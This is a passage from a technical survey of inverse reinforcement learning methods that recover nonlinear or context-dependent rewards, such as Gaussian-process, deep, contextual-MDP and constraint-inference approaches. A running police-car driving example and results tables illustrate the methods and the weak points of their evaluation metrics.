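It repeats two steps. The first finds rewards for the whole state space that make the demonstrated actions optimal, while staying as close as possible to what the current features can express. The second fits a regression tree to those rewards, a technique that *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) mentions in its survey of earlier work. A regression tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the speed above 2?" followed by "Is a police vehicle within two car-lengths?", and assigns one reward to each final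 group. Each group is defined by a conjunction of answers, so "fast and near police" becomes a feature with its own weight. The tree leaves out features that don't help predict the reward.

The researchers compared the method with two linear ones. Maximum margin planning searches for weights that make the demonstrated path score higher than the alternatives by a wide margin. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method searches for policies that match the demonstrator's feature counts. The experts followed either the police rule or a rule against speeding in the right-hand lane. Both rules depend on a product of two features.

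| Method | Right-lane rule: feature-expectation distance | Right-lane rule: average speed | Police rule: feature-expectation distance | Police rule: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 2.410 | 0 | 2.375 |
| Feature construction | 0.025 | 2.314 | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| Boosted planning, started from a speed feature | 0.088 | 2.410 | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| Boosted planning, started from a lane feature | 0.086 | 1.503 | 0.067 | 1.795 |
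| Boosted planning | 0.113 | 1.068 | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.111 | 1.068 | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.202 | 1.054 | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random baseline | 0.220 | 1.053 | 0.184 | 1.053 |

On the right-lane rule, feature construction had a feature-expectation distance of 0.025, against 0.111 and 0.202 for the linear methods. The linear methods failed because their policies drove too slowly. With an average speed of 1.068 and a minimum of 1, a car can spend at most about 3 per cent of its time at speed 3 or 4. Both linear policies would therefore have had few chances to break either rule, and counting violations alone would have made them look better than they were.

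Linearity was not the only cause, since boosted planning can represent a combination such as "fast and near police" and still did no better than plain maximum margin planning. The boosted method trains decision trees to distinguish the states on the demonstrated path from those on the best path under the current reward, and it adds the trees as new features. Levine and colleagues attribute its lack of improvement to the many irrelevant features, which it cannot discard. The comparison therefore tests feature selection as much as nonlinearity.

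The researchers then started boosted planning with one feature they knew to be relevant, the indicator for speed 1. On the right-lane rule, the resulting policy matched the expert's average speed of 2.410 to three decimal places, but an average doesn't show where the car went fast. Their videos showed the policy sometimes speeding in the right-hand lane, and under the police rule the same variant frequently sped near police cars.

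The other summary scores were also poor indicators of rule-breaking. The share of wrongly predicted actions was 24.1 per cent for this variant and 22.9 per cent for feature construction. Feature-expectation distance differed clearly between those two, but it also ranked both rule-breaking variants ahead of the linear planner that drove at speed 1. The researchers found the violations by watching the policies drive and did not report how often the violations occurred.

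### Treating the reward as a Gaussian process

Feature construction requires demonstrations without mistakes, because it searches for a reward that makes every demonstrated action optimal. Levine and colleagues removed this requirement in 2011 by combining the maximum-entropy model with a Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the function's values at two inputs vary together. People normally use Gaussian processes to interpolate between measured values, such as temperatures at weather stations. Inverse reinforcement learning has no measured rewards, so the method must infer the reward values as well as interpolate between them.

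The method first chooses a limited set of states, called inducing points, and treats the reward at each one as an unknown number. The set contains every state in the demonstrations and some others picked at random. Including all states would be slow, because the method repeatedly inverts a matrix, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of points. Two well-placed points could in principle be enough for a reward with only two flat regions.

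The kernel compares two states x and x′ feature by feature:

k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Σₖ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² )

Here β sets the overall variance, and each λₖ sets the importance of one feature. Suppose two states differ by 2 on a single feature. If that feature's λ is 1, the difference multiplies the kernel by exp(−2), or about 0.14, so the two rewards are nearly unrelated. If λ is 0.01, the factor is about 0.98, and the rewards must be almost equal. Learning the λs therefore means learning which features matter. On the police task, the distance to a police vehicle should get a large λ, and the distance to a civilian motorcycle a small one.

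The kernel can also represent the interaction between speed and police. The exponential of a sum is a product, so two states are similar only if they agree on every important feature. "Fast near police" is not similar to "fast on the open road" or to "slow near police", so the reward for "fast near police" can be strongly negative without affecting the other two.

Once the inducing points have rewards u, the method computes the reward of every other state from

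r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u

where K_uu contains the kernel values between pairs of inducing points, and K_ru those between the other states and the inducing points. A Gaussian process also supplies an uncertainty for each of these rewards, which the method ignores.

To choose u, λ and β, the method maximises a sum of two log-likelihoods. One is the maximum-entropy log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The other measures how plausible the rewards are under the kernel:

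−½ uᵀ K_uu⁻¹ u − ½ log |K_uu| + log P(λ, β) + constant

The first term penalizes very different rewards for similar states. The second favours simple kernels, under which the rewards at different points vary together. Giving every demonstrated state its own reward might explain the actions slightly better, but these two terms would lower the score by more than the better fit raised it.

If nothing else restrains it, the plausibility score grows without limit as every λ approaches zero and all the inducing points become interchangeable. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a prior that penalises near-perfect dependence between points. They also add a penalty, Σ log(λₖ + 1), which pushes the λs of unneeded features towards zero.

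The kernel as described favours rewards that change smoothly, but the police rule has a sharp edge at two car-lengths. For such cases they pass each feature through an S-shaped function before comparing states:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(x − m) / ℓ ))

The centre m sets the location of the edge, and the scale ℓ sets its sharpness. With m = 2 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 3 and 10 car-lengths become 0.993 and 1.000, which are nearly equal, while distances of 1.5 and 2.5 become 0.08 and 0.92. The method learns m and ℓ along with its other parameters.

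This warped kernel makes the optimisation harder. As ℓ shrinks, the edge becomes so sharp that a small shift in m changes almost nothing, and the search no longer has a slope to follow. If m is then at five car-lengths when it should be at two, it stays at that local optimum. The remedy was to restart the search a few times from random values and keep the best result.

After training, the program can compute the features of a new road and apply the same interpolation formula to calculate the rewards there, without further demonstrations.

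### Coloured objects on a grid

Levine and colleagues first tested the method on a 32 by 32 grid containing randomly placed coloured objects. An agent can move in four directions or stay still, and each action has a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by a random move. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of colour 1 and within two cells of colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. Colour 2 is therefore the context that determines whether being near colour 1 is good or bad, and the other colours don't affect the reward.

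The demonstrations were eight-step paths drawn from the maximum-entropy policy for the true reward. With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian-process method consistently recovered rewards that performed as well as the true one, even though 16 paths contain only 128 decisions on a grid of 1,024 cells. With 32 demonstrations, it continued to do so as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. The linear maximum-entropy method improved with more data, but it was limited because it could not represent the combination. The 2010 feature-construction method also performed worse than the Gaussian-process method, probably because the demonstrations contained mistakes. It produced an over-complicated reward under which those mistakes would have been optimal.

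The simulated expert made its mistakes according to exactly the choice model that the method assumes, so the test suits the method in a way the researchers did not emphasise. Choi and Kim later tried a different kind of error, with an expert that acts at random on a fifth of its moves. On those demonstrations, their own method outperformed both the Gaussian process and the 2010 method.

Choi and Kim returned to explicit conjunctions, but in a Bayesian form. They defined a prior probability over all possible sets of conjunctions, which favours small sets, and sampled sets and weights in proportion to how well they explain the demonstrations. A state can satisfy several of their conjunctions at once. In the 2010 tree each state belongs to only one group, which is one reason why the tree needed 21 features on a grid where Choi and Kim's method found four:

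| Learned feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Colour 1 within 3 cells and colour 2 within 2 | 8.61 |
| Colour 1 within 3 and colour 2 not within 2 | −11.53 |
| Colour 1 within 3, colour 2 not within 2, and colour 3 within 9 | −7.29 |
| Colour 3 not within 9 | 0.51 |

The true reward was 1 near both colours and −2 near colour 1 alone, and both distance limits in the table are exactly right. Such limits cannot be read off an interpolated reward surface. But the table also contains an error that a low expected value difference would not reveal. Colour 3 has no effect on the true reward, but the learned penalty near colour 1 alone is 18.82 when an object of colour 3 is within nine cells and 11.02 when it is not. The learned bonus near both colours is 8.61 in the first case and 9.12 in the second, so the penalty is 2.2 times the bonus with colour 3 nearby and 1.2 times the bonus without it, while the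 true ratio is 2. On a grid where the agent avoids these cells under either penalty, its behaviour would be the same, but the difference would matter if someone used the reward to decide when to enter such a cell despite the penalty.

### From one stretch of highway to another

For the highway test, Levine and colleagues generated 32-step demonstrations of the police task on roads 64 car-lengths long. They varied the number of demonstrations from 2 to 64 and repeated each test with eight random environments. People also demonstrated the same rule in the simulator.

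With distances converted to yes-or-no features, the Gaussian-process method was only modestly better than the earlier methods on the training roads, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had found rewards that worked on the training road but depended on the wrong features. A single stretch of road has only a few police vehicles, so other features can help pick out the places where the expert slowed down, but the police are elsewhere on a new road. With continuous distances, the linear methods did poorly even on the training road. Results were similar for the rule against speeding in the right-hand lane.

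*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the error in a new environment into two parts, one from the recovered reward and one from imperfect knowledge of how the environment behaves. Levine and colleagues' planner knew the exact dynamics of each new road, so all of the loss on those roads came from errors in the recovered reward. In a real car, both kinds of error would be present.

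The researchers state that they chose the tasks to be hard for methods that use weighted sums. They expect the linear maximum-entropy method to do about as well as theirs when someone already knows features that make the true reward linear, which on the police task would mean adding FP by hand. Their results therefore show only that a nonlinear method can find an exception nobody listed, provided that the features include the speed and distance on which the exception depends, and not that nonlinear methods are better in general.

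Choi and Kim repeated the police task on ten random highways, using 200-step demonstrations from an expert that made no mistakes. Their method did slightly worse than the Gaussian process and better than the 2010 method. Both their method and the Gaussian process produced reward maps that closely resembled the true one.

### Neural networks and deeper processes

A neural network can also represent the reward. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the maximum-entropy model trains one with little modification. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights θ is

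Σₛ ( μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)] ) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

Here μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrator visited state s, and E[μ(s)] is how often the model predicts visits under the current reward. If the demonstrator visited a state more often than predicted, its reward needs to be higher, and backpropagation computes how to change the network's weights to raise it. For a linear reward, ∂r/∂θ is the list of features, and the formula reduces to matching feature counts, as in Ziebart's original method.

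On the coloured grid, a network with two hidden layers needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to reach the same performance, and it was slightly more prone to learn from irrelevant colours. The network's computational advantage is that its evaluation time does not depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas the Gaussian process needs more inducing points as the reward becomes more complicated.

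Wulfmeier and colleagues also designed a task on which the Gaussian process does badly. Every cell of a grid is red or blue, and the features are the colours in the surrounding three-by-three block. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell can turn the best state into the worst, although a kernel treats the two as very similar. Conjunctions do no better, because each of the 126 ways to have exactly four blue cells needs its own. The network learned the counting rule and outperformed both methods. A Gaussian process with this kind of kernel therefore works when similar situations have similar rewards, apart from a few abrupt changes, as they do under the police rule.

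Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, tried to combine the strengths of the two approaches. They stacked two Gaussian processes, with the top one converting the given features into new features and the bottom one computing the reward from those. On the red-and-blue grid, the new features separated states with different rewards that the original features had mixed together. The ordinary Gaussian process performed acceptably on the training grids, but the deep version was much better on new grids.

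They also ran the police task, with a top speed three times that of traffic. The deep version had the lowest expected value difference and, in a comparison using 64 demonstrations, the lowest probability of speeding. The probability of speeding measures compliance with the rule directly, unlike average speed and feature-expectation distance. However, the highway results for expected value difference come only from the training roads, where Levine and colleagues had found that even a reward based on the wrong features can look adequate.

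### Nonlinear rewards in 2025 and 2026

Neural rewards are now common in practice, but much of the theory still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose environments for collecting demonstrations so that the recovered reward will transfer. It assumes that the reward is linear in its unknown parameters and describes this assumption as standard. Such a reward can represent the police rule if FP is one of the features, but not otherwise.

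*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) compares recovered rewards directly with the true ones in a simulated task with continuous states, where one action always has a reward of zero. This anchor removes the ambiguity that normally makes such comparisons misleading. After 5,000 trajectories, the mean squared error was 2.253 for an earlier neural method, DeepPQR, and 0.443 for the new method, GenPQR, using the same anchor. A version of GenPQR that instead took its reference point from separate data on outcomes had an error of 0.210. These three figures weight errors by the expert's behaviour, so mistakes about things the expert rarely does count for little. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while both versions of GenPQR stayed below 0.5.

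Correlation with the true reward is another direct measure. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses ordinary and rank correlation, which stay the same if the reward is doubled or a constant is added to it. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a setting more like the police rule, in which simulated robots incur random penalties under certain safety-related conditions. The method infers a distribution of rewards instead of a single value, and its estimated average return had a correlation of 0.92 with the true average.

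A recovered reward can correlate highly with the true one and still miss an exception. Suppose half of all samples show slow driving, and one in 500 shows speeding near police. If the true reward is F − 3FP, a recovered reward that ignores police would have a correlation of about 0.97 with it. The correlation would fall to 0.85 if one sample in 100 showed speeding near police. Computing the correlation only over samples near police would expose the error.

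Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reran the 2011 grid test with a much more compact kind of nonlinear reward. Their method learns a single ideal point and scores each situation by its distance d from that point:

R = −½ d²

In flat space, a squared distance is a sum of one term per feature, so the reward adds up separate effects and the police-car proof applies to it. Rusu and colleagues instead use hyperbolic space, a curved space where distance does not split this way. On grids of 32 by 32 cells with 50 objects, their two hyperbolic versions had a lower expected value difference than the flat version, the linear maximum-entropy method and a neural network. The ranking was the same on four new arrangements of the objects. They did not test the 2011 Gaussian process, so the results do not show whether the hyperbolic versions do better than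 it.

They also fitted the methods to the paths of visitors in a museum gallery, using the visitor's position and the distances to 13 exhibits. The better hyperbolic version predicted the four test paths most accurately, and it had 15 parameters while the neural network had 1,601. Four paths are too few to show a general advantage, but the result suggests that a reward can include interactions without needing many parameters.

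Rusu and colleagues' check for interactions is also useful with other methods. They vary two features while holding the rest fixed, fit the best sum of separate effects to the resulting rewards, and examine the errors. For the police reward, speeding changes the value from 0 to 1 on the open road and from 0 to −2 near police. The best sum of separate effects misses each of these four values by 0.75. The gain from speeding near police minus the gain on the open road is −2 − 1 = −3, which is the weight on FP. Anyone with a fitted network could run this check on speed and police distance without knowing the true reward. In the museum, only the hyperbolic models showed an interaction. This alone is weak evidence about visitors because the models' formula has interactions built in. Rusu and colleagues also compared the pattern with which exhibits the same people tended to approach.

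Progress on uncertainty has been clearer. In 2011 Levine and colleagues suggested using the uncertainty that their Gaussian process discarded, so that a cautious policy could avoid situations where the reward was in doubt. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a full probability distribution over rewards at a scale that earlier methods of this kind could not handle. They avoid the slowest part of the older procedure, which solves a planning problem after every adjustment to the reward. Their network estimates the values Q directly and computes the reward from them:

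R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Going from Q to R takes one step, whereas going from R to Q requires planning over the whole future.

The experimenters tested the method on 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90.1 per cent of cells, compared with 52.1 per cent for AVRIL, a method from 2021. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy 100, its policies averaged 70.8, compared with −22.2 for AVRIL and 75.4 for a slow sampling method that served as the reference. The conditions were favourable for the intervals because the method's prior was the same distribution from which the experimenters had drawn the rewards, and nobody would know that distribution for a human driver.

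The cautious policies brought little benefit. Bajgar and colleagues trained one to do well in the worst 10 per cent of cases under the method's own uncertainty. Its worst-case score under the reference method's distribution over rewards was 49.7, compared with 49.0 for the ordinary policy, a difference well within the margin of error. It scored 66.9 under the true reward, lower than the ordinary policy's 70.8.

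The method also learns from raw images. It scored 19.7 in the Atari game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, another Atari game, after learning from 20 demonstrations of each. IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that gives no uncertainty estimates, scored 20.0 and 740.

Bajgar and colleagues tested their method on driving in Highway Env, a widely available simulator that rewards the car for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, and penalises it for crashing or leaving the road. Their method needed fewer demonstrations than its rivals to reach expert-level driving, but every method reached that level with three demonstrations, including behaviour cloning, which infers no reward. The simulator has no police, and its reward for speed doesn't depend on who is nearby, so a method could do perfectly on this test with a reward that the police-car proof rules out.

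## Simulated tasks in which the context changes the reward

In the police-car task, the distance to a police vehicle is one of many features, and a nonlinear reward has to discover how it combines with speed. Other methods treat such circumstances as a separate input, called the context. The context c might describe the weather or the type of vehicle, and it sets the weights of an otherwise ordinary reward:

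r(s, c) = w₁(c)f₁(s) + w₂(c)f₂(s) + … + wₖ(c)fₖ(s)

If the weight on speeding is 1 on an open road and −2 near the police, the reward is again F − 3FP. The method includes the product of context and speed from the start and only needs to learn its coefficient, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as context.

The reward can also be a single nonlinear function that takes the context as an extra input. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) uses such a reward, which depends on the traveller's position, the destination and purpose of the trip, the time of day and the weather. This puts fewer restrictions on the reward, but the network has to learn which features the context affects.

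Keeping the context separate also makes planning easier when the driver's actions do not affect the context, because the planner can then take it as given instead of predicting it along with the rest of the state. This is true of the weather but not of the distance to a police car, which changes when the driver speeds.

### Contextual decision processes

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, studied contextual Markov decision processes, in which each context has its own reward and possibly its own transition probabilities. The context stays the same for a whole episode, like a patient's age during a hospital stay. In their theory it is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the weights are

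w(c) = cᵀW

where the matrix W has one row of feature weights for each entry of the context. The context (1, 0, 0) uses the first row, and (½, 0, ½) uses the average of the first and third.

They tested this on a simulated three-lane highway. The car picks one of three speeds at the start and then steers left or right around a slower car, on the road or off it. There are 1,531 states: the starting state, and 1,530 combinations of speed and the two cars' positions. The features are the car's speed, whether it has avoided a collision, and whether it is on the road. In one experiment the true weights, before rescaling, were:

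| Context | Speed | No collision | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |

The first row would suit a bus, and the third would suit an ambulance that cuts across the grass. The second row rewards collisions, which no real driver wants, but Belogolovsky and colleagues chose the numbers to produce varied behaviour rather than to describe actual drivers. Averaging the first and third rows gives weights of −0.125, 0.875 and 0, which describe a driver who cares about little except avoiding a collision.

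To learn W, the algorithm starts with a guess. For each demonstrated context, it computes the weights, finds the best policy under them, and compares that policy's feature counts μ with the expert's counts μ_E. It then adjusts every entry of the matrix:

W_ij ← W_ij − α cᵢ (μⱼ − μ_E,ⱼ)

where α is the step size. Suppose the context is (½, 0, ½), α is 0.1, and the learner's total for speed is 2 higher than the expert's. The speed weights in the first and third rows then fall by 0.1 × ½ × 2 = 0.1, and the second row does not change. The updates reduce the amount by which the learner's policy outearns the expert's under the learner's own reward. This loss is convex in W, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum. It would also be zero if W contained only zeros, so the algorithm rescales the matrix to a fixed size after each step.

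Belogolovsky and colleagues evaluated the driving on 80 contexts held out from training and averaged the results over five training sequences. All their methods eventually matched the expert's true reward. Using a single 40-step trip per context, instead of the expert's exact feature counts, made little difference. The learned policies did not always choose the expert's actions, because different steering can earn the same reward. The test favoured the methods in that the true reward had exactly the form they assumed.

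One could instead add the context to the state and use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but this multiplies the number of states by the number of contexts. On a grid of 12 cells, each round of training with this approach took longer as the number of contexts grew. The time per round stayed constant for the contextual method, which plans for only one context per round.

The matrix W can only produce weighted sums of its rows, so it represents a rule with a threshold poorly. In a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Belogolovsky and colleagues used one set of reward weights for patients above a certain age and another for everyone else. When they replaced W with a neural network, their method needed far fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning to treat new patients well.

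They then used the records of 14,591 real patients to predict doctors' doses of drugs that maintain blood pressure. On held-out patients, the neural version matched 83.7 per cent of the doctors' choices, behaviour cloning 73.1 per cent and the linear version 45.2 per cent. A linear map from context to weights therefore fits these decisions badly. The evidence that context itself helps is weaker, because they did not test the neural method without context, and two earlier methods had reached 80 and 79 per cent on similar data.

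### Norms that apply only in some contexts

A context fixed for a whole episode cannot represent a rule that starts to apply halfway through a trip. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lets the context change at every step. In one example, a household robot should respect people's privacy when it enters a bathroom but need not do so in the kitchen.

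Their method learns one reward for the robot's main task and another for each social norm. It also learns an activation function, a small neural network that takes the current state and context as input and gives each reward a non-negative score, with the scores summing to 1. The demonstrations include the context but aren't labeled with the norm the expert was following, so the method must infer it from the expert's actions. The robot can then act on an average of the rewards weighted by their scores, or on the highest-scoring reward alone.

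These two options can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose cleaning the bathroom now has a reward of 1, entering while someone is inside has a penalty of 10 under the privacy norm, and the norm's activation score is only 0.1. The blended value of entering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the robot stays out. If it follows only the reward with the highest activation score, it goes in. With a penalty of 5, the blended value would be 0.4 and the robot would go in under either option. An active norm is therefore a penalty, not a hard constraint.

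Guo and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not affect the context, so their method can plan for each reward separately instead of adding the context to the state. In one of their tasks, a robot waiter crosses a 15 by 15 map to reach the kitchen. On the way, it should go to the nearest guest who wants a drink or snack and keep away from the others. Each of the five guests either wants service or does not, which makes 32 possible contexts. Adding these to the state would turn 225 states into 7,200, and the computation in each planning step grows with the square of the number of states. Planning separately for six rewards, one for each guest and one for the main task, takes about 170 times less computation. However, the method calculates the value of each reward as if that reward would always apply, so the robot cannot prepare for a norm that is about to become active.

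The method learned from 500 simulated expert trajectories, and its waiter eventually helped and avoided guests much as the expert did. In a harder task, a supply car follows a marathon runner who is faster than the car and sometimes stops for four time steps. The car should reach the runner during a stop but stay away from the supply point if the runner is only passing through. With one supply point, the new method and three older ones all learned to help every time. Two of the older methods, including the linear maximum-entropy method, did not learn when to stay away, while the new method's car never went to the supply point at the wrong time.

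With five supply points, Guo and colleagues compared their method only with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, because the other two methods had become too slow. The Bayesian method was worse at helping, and its rate of unwanted visits did not change. Guo and colleagues explain that its car never caught up with the runner, so the method had no chance to learn the difference between the two situations. A low rate of unwanted visits is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of successful help.

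### Sharing what contexts have in common

*Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Hsu and Lee, 2022) addresses how quickly the number of contexts grows as variables are added. Its example has four context variables with 20, 30, 10 and 20 possible values, which give up to 120,000 contexts, and learning a separate reward for each would require as many sets of parameters. The method instead arranges the variables in a graph and gives each variable its own neural network module, with different parameters for each value. It builds the reward for a context by connecting the modules along a path through the graph. By the paper's count, this takes about 1,250 sets of parameters. A demonstration in one context also improves the modules which that context shares with others.

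One test was driving through a junction on a 32 by 32 grid. Two context variables set whether traffic kept to the left or the right, and whether the car was going straight, turning left or turning right. The reward was −10 for driving in the wrong lane, −5 for mounting the central divider and +1 for getting through the junction.

Every method received the same context labels, so the experiment directly compared treating contexts separately with using a single reward function. The linear maximum-entropy method did badly, as expected, because a label in a weighted sum cannot change which action is best. Wulfmeier and colleagues' neural network could in principle use the labels. It learned to distinguish left-hand from right-hand traffic, but it mixed up going straight and turning. The hierarchy recovered a reward close to the true one.

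Gao and colleagues also used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, where the network turned an overhead view into a map of costs around the car. They had no true reward there, so they could only measure how well each method reproduced the demonstrated driving. The table gives the typical distance between the predicted and demonstrated paths for the single network, a method that learns a nearly independent reward for each context, and the hierarchy.

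| Method | Full routes | Junctions only |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with context labels | 0.713 m | 2.248 m |
| Nearly independent reward per context | 0.542 m | 0.434 m |
| Context hierarchy | 0.440 m | 0.234 m |

The single network's error was almost ten times the hierarchy's at junctions, but only 1.6 times as large over full routes, because most of a route looks the same whichever way the driver intends to turn. Giving each context its own reward produced about 90 per cent of the improvement at junctions, and the hierarchy produced the rest.

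### Calibrated features

All of these methods learn how the context changes the reward as a whole. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that a person's priorities often stay the same while the context changes how much a particular feature matters. Someone who values safety over speed still does when the stove is off, but a robot arm's distance from the stove no longer affects safety.

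The method therefore learns how context affects each feature separately from the person's priorities. A calibrated feature takes an ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, and the full state, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the robot respects that feature in that state. With the stove off, the number should be the same at any distance. The reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features, and its weights represent the person's priorities. If those priorities change, only the weights need relearning.

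The method learns from human comparisons, not demonstrations. To learn a calibrated feature, it shows a person two situations, and the person says in which one the robot respects that feature better, or that there is no difference. It then learns the weights from the person's overall preferences between pairs of situations. Both steps use the logit model from the first section, with the calibrated feature or the reward in place of Q. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues say that the second step could use demonstrations, but they did not test this.

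They simulated a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil near a stove, a laptop or a person, and compared their method with networks trained on preferences for several tasks at once. Their method reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many overall preferences, and was up to 15 per cent better when given 5 to 10 of them. These counts exclude the 100 comparisons each method used to learn its features, so needing 10 preferences instead of 100 would reduce the total from 200 to 110. The researchers also told their method which feature depended on the context. Its lead was smaller when all three features depended on the context.

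Twelve people then taught the system how a utensil's distance from a person and from a stove should depend on context, answering 100 comparisons for each distance. They rated models trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers above the uncalibrated feature, and the ratings levelled off after 50. For distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five variations. Participants judged how well the models captured what they wanted, because there was no true answer to compare the models with. The study did not test a complete reward or a robot's behaviour.

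### Contexts missing from the demonstrations

Belogolovsky and colleagues' 80 test contexts were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training contexts and were blends of the same three rows. For contexts with the same dynamics, they prove that a policy assembled from those for known contexts loses at most

2 φ_max D / (1 − γ)

where D is the largest difference in any entry between the new context and the nearest known one, and φ_max limits the size of the reward. If φ_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The possible loss is 1 when D is 0.05, but 10 when D is 0.5, so the guarantee is of little use far from the known contexts. The proof also takes W as known. If the second entry of the context were zero in every demonstration, the learning rule would never correct the second row, and its weights would reflect the initial guess.

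If two circumstances always change together, varying the context is not enough to identify which one affects the reward. Suppose that in every demonstration, a driver slows down outside a school during school hours, when children are near the road, and speeds past it in the evening, when there are none. The driver may be responding to the time of day or to the children. The table shows the reward for speeding under each explanation, with slow driving worth 0.

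| Context | Demonstrated? | Driver responds to the clock | Driver responds to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| School hours, children near the road | Yes | −2 | −2 |
| Evening, no children | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Evening, children near the road | No | 1 | −2 |

Each demonstration is equally probable under both rewards, so no number of additional trips of the same two kinds would distinguish them. But on an evening with children near the road, a driver who responds to the clock would usually speed, and one who responds to children rarely would. Averaging the rewards that fit the data, as Lazzati and Metelli propose, would give speeding a value of −0.5 if the two were assumed to be equally likely. The program would then slow down because of that assumption, not because of anything in the demonstrations.

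Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had a similar problem in simulation. An arm directly over the stove scored 1 for stove distance if the stove was off and 0 at the slightest heat. The program drew the heat at random between 0 and 1, so it almost never drew exactly 0, and the learned feature failed to treat distance as irrelevant when the stove was off. The researchers attribute such failures to random sampling that misses important situations. The problem did not appear in their user study, which used a fixed set of heat levels.

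The context may also vary across demonstrations without being recorded. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which B is better and a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. A program that followed this reward would always choose B, which would be wrong for most patients in a hospital where most have low blood pressure.

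Benac and colleagues simulated an agent that turned left or right at the centre of a map according to a hidden instruction. The learner was given only the agent's position. It predicted 67.9 per cent of the agent's actions correctly where the paths divided, and predicted actions almost perfectly elsewhere. The researchers then added a separate correction to the shared reward for each trajectory, keeping the corrections as small as possible. Accuracy where the paths divided rose to 99.6 per cent.

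The method fits each correction after seeing which way the agent went, so that figure does not show that it recovered the instruction, and it could not predict the turn in a new trajectory. The size of the corrections is more informative because it estimates how much the record leaves out. It was 1.2 for one hidden instruction and 2.7 when two independent instructions governed two turns. In real intensive-care data, it fell from 13.7 to 5.6 when the learner received all the recorded measurements instead of only the time. The estimate assumes that the experts acted almost optimally, so it would count any mistakes by the doctors as missing information.

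Demonstrations can sometimes reveal an unrecorded context if the possible contexts and their rewards are already known. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to infer which context applies in each state. The driver from the first section held back nine times out of ten near police and two times out of ten on an open road. If both contexts are equally likely beforehand, seeing this driver hold back once raises the probability of police nearby to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. This calculation requires knowing how often the driver holds back in each context.

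*Masked IRL* (2025) supplements the demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. A language model uses both to mark parts of the state as irrelevant, and training penalises the reward for depending on those parts. In the school example, an instruction to watch out for children could lead the model to mark the clock as irrelevant. If the driver was actually obeying a timed speed limit, that mistake could not be detected from the demonstrations.

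## Inferring constraints that were built into a simulator

A program that learns a penalty for breaking a rule, even a penalty that depends on context, can still break the rule when the gain is large enough. Constraint inference is instead used to learn hard constraints, which rule out an action whatever the gain. Researchers mostly test it by imposing constraints in a simulator, such as a line that a robot may not cross, and checking whether the learned policy respects them.

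### The most probable paths that nobody took

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a procedure that most of the later methods build on. The procedure starts from a model of the task without the constraints. For example, a general model of driving might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car might stay below 100 km/h because of the law and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. Demonstrations look the same whether a limit is legal or physical, so the method treats both kinds as constraints.

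A candidate constraint C bans a state, an action or a feature. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of N demonstrations D with total nominal reward R(D) is

P(D | C) = exp( R(D) ) / Z(C)ᴺ

if none of them breaks C, and zero if any of them does. Z(C) adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that C still allows. The nominal reward is fixed, so the top of the fraction is the same for every candidate, and the most likely constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C). In other words, the method looks for the ban that removes the most probable paths without removing any path that a demonstrator took.

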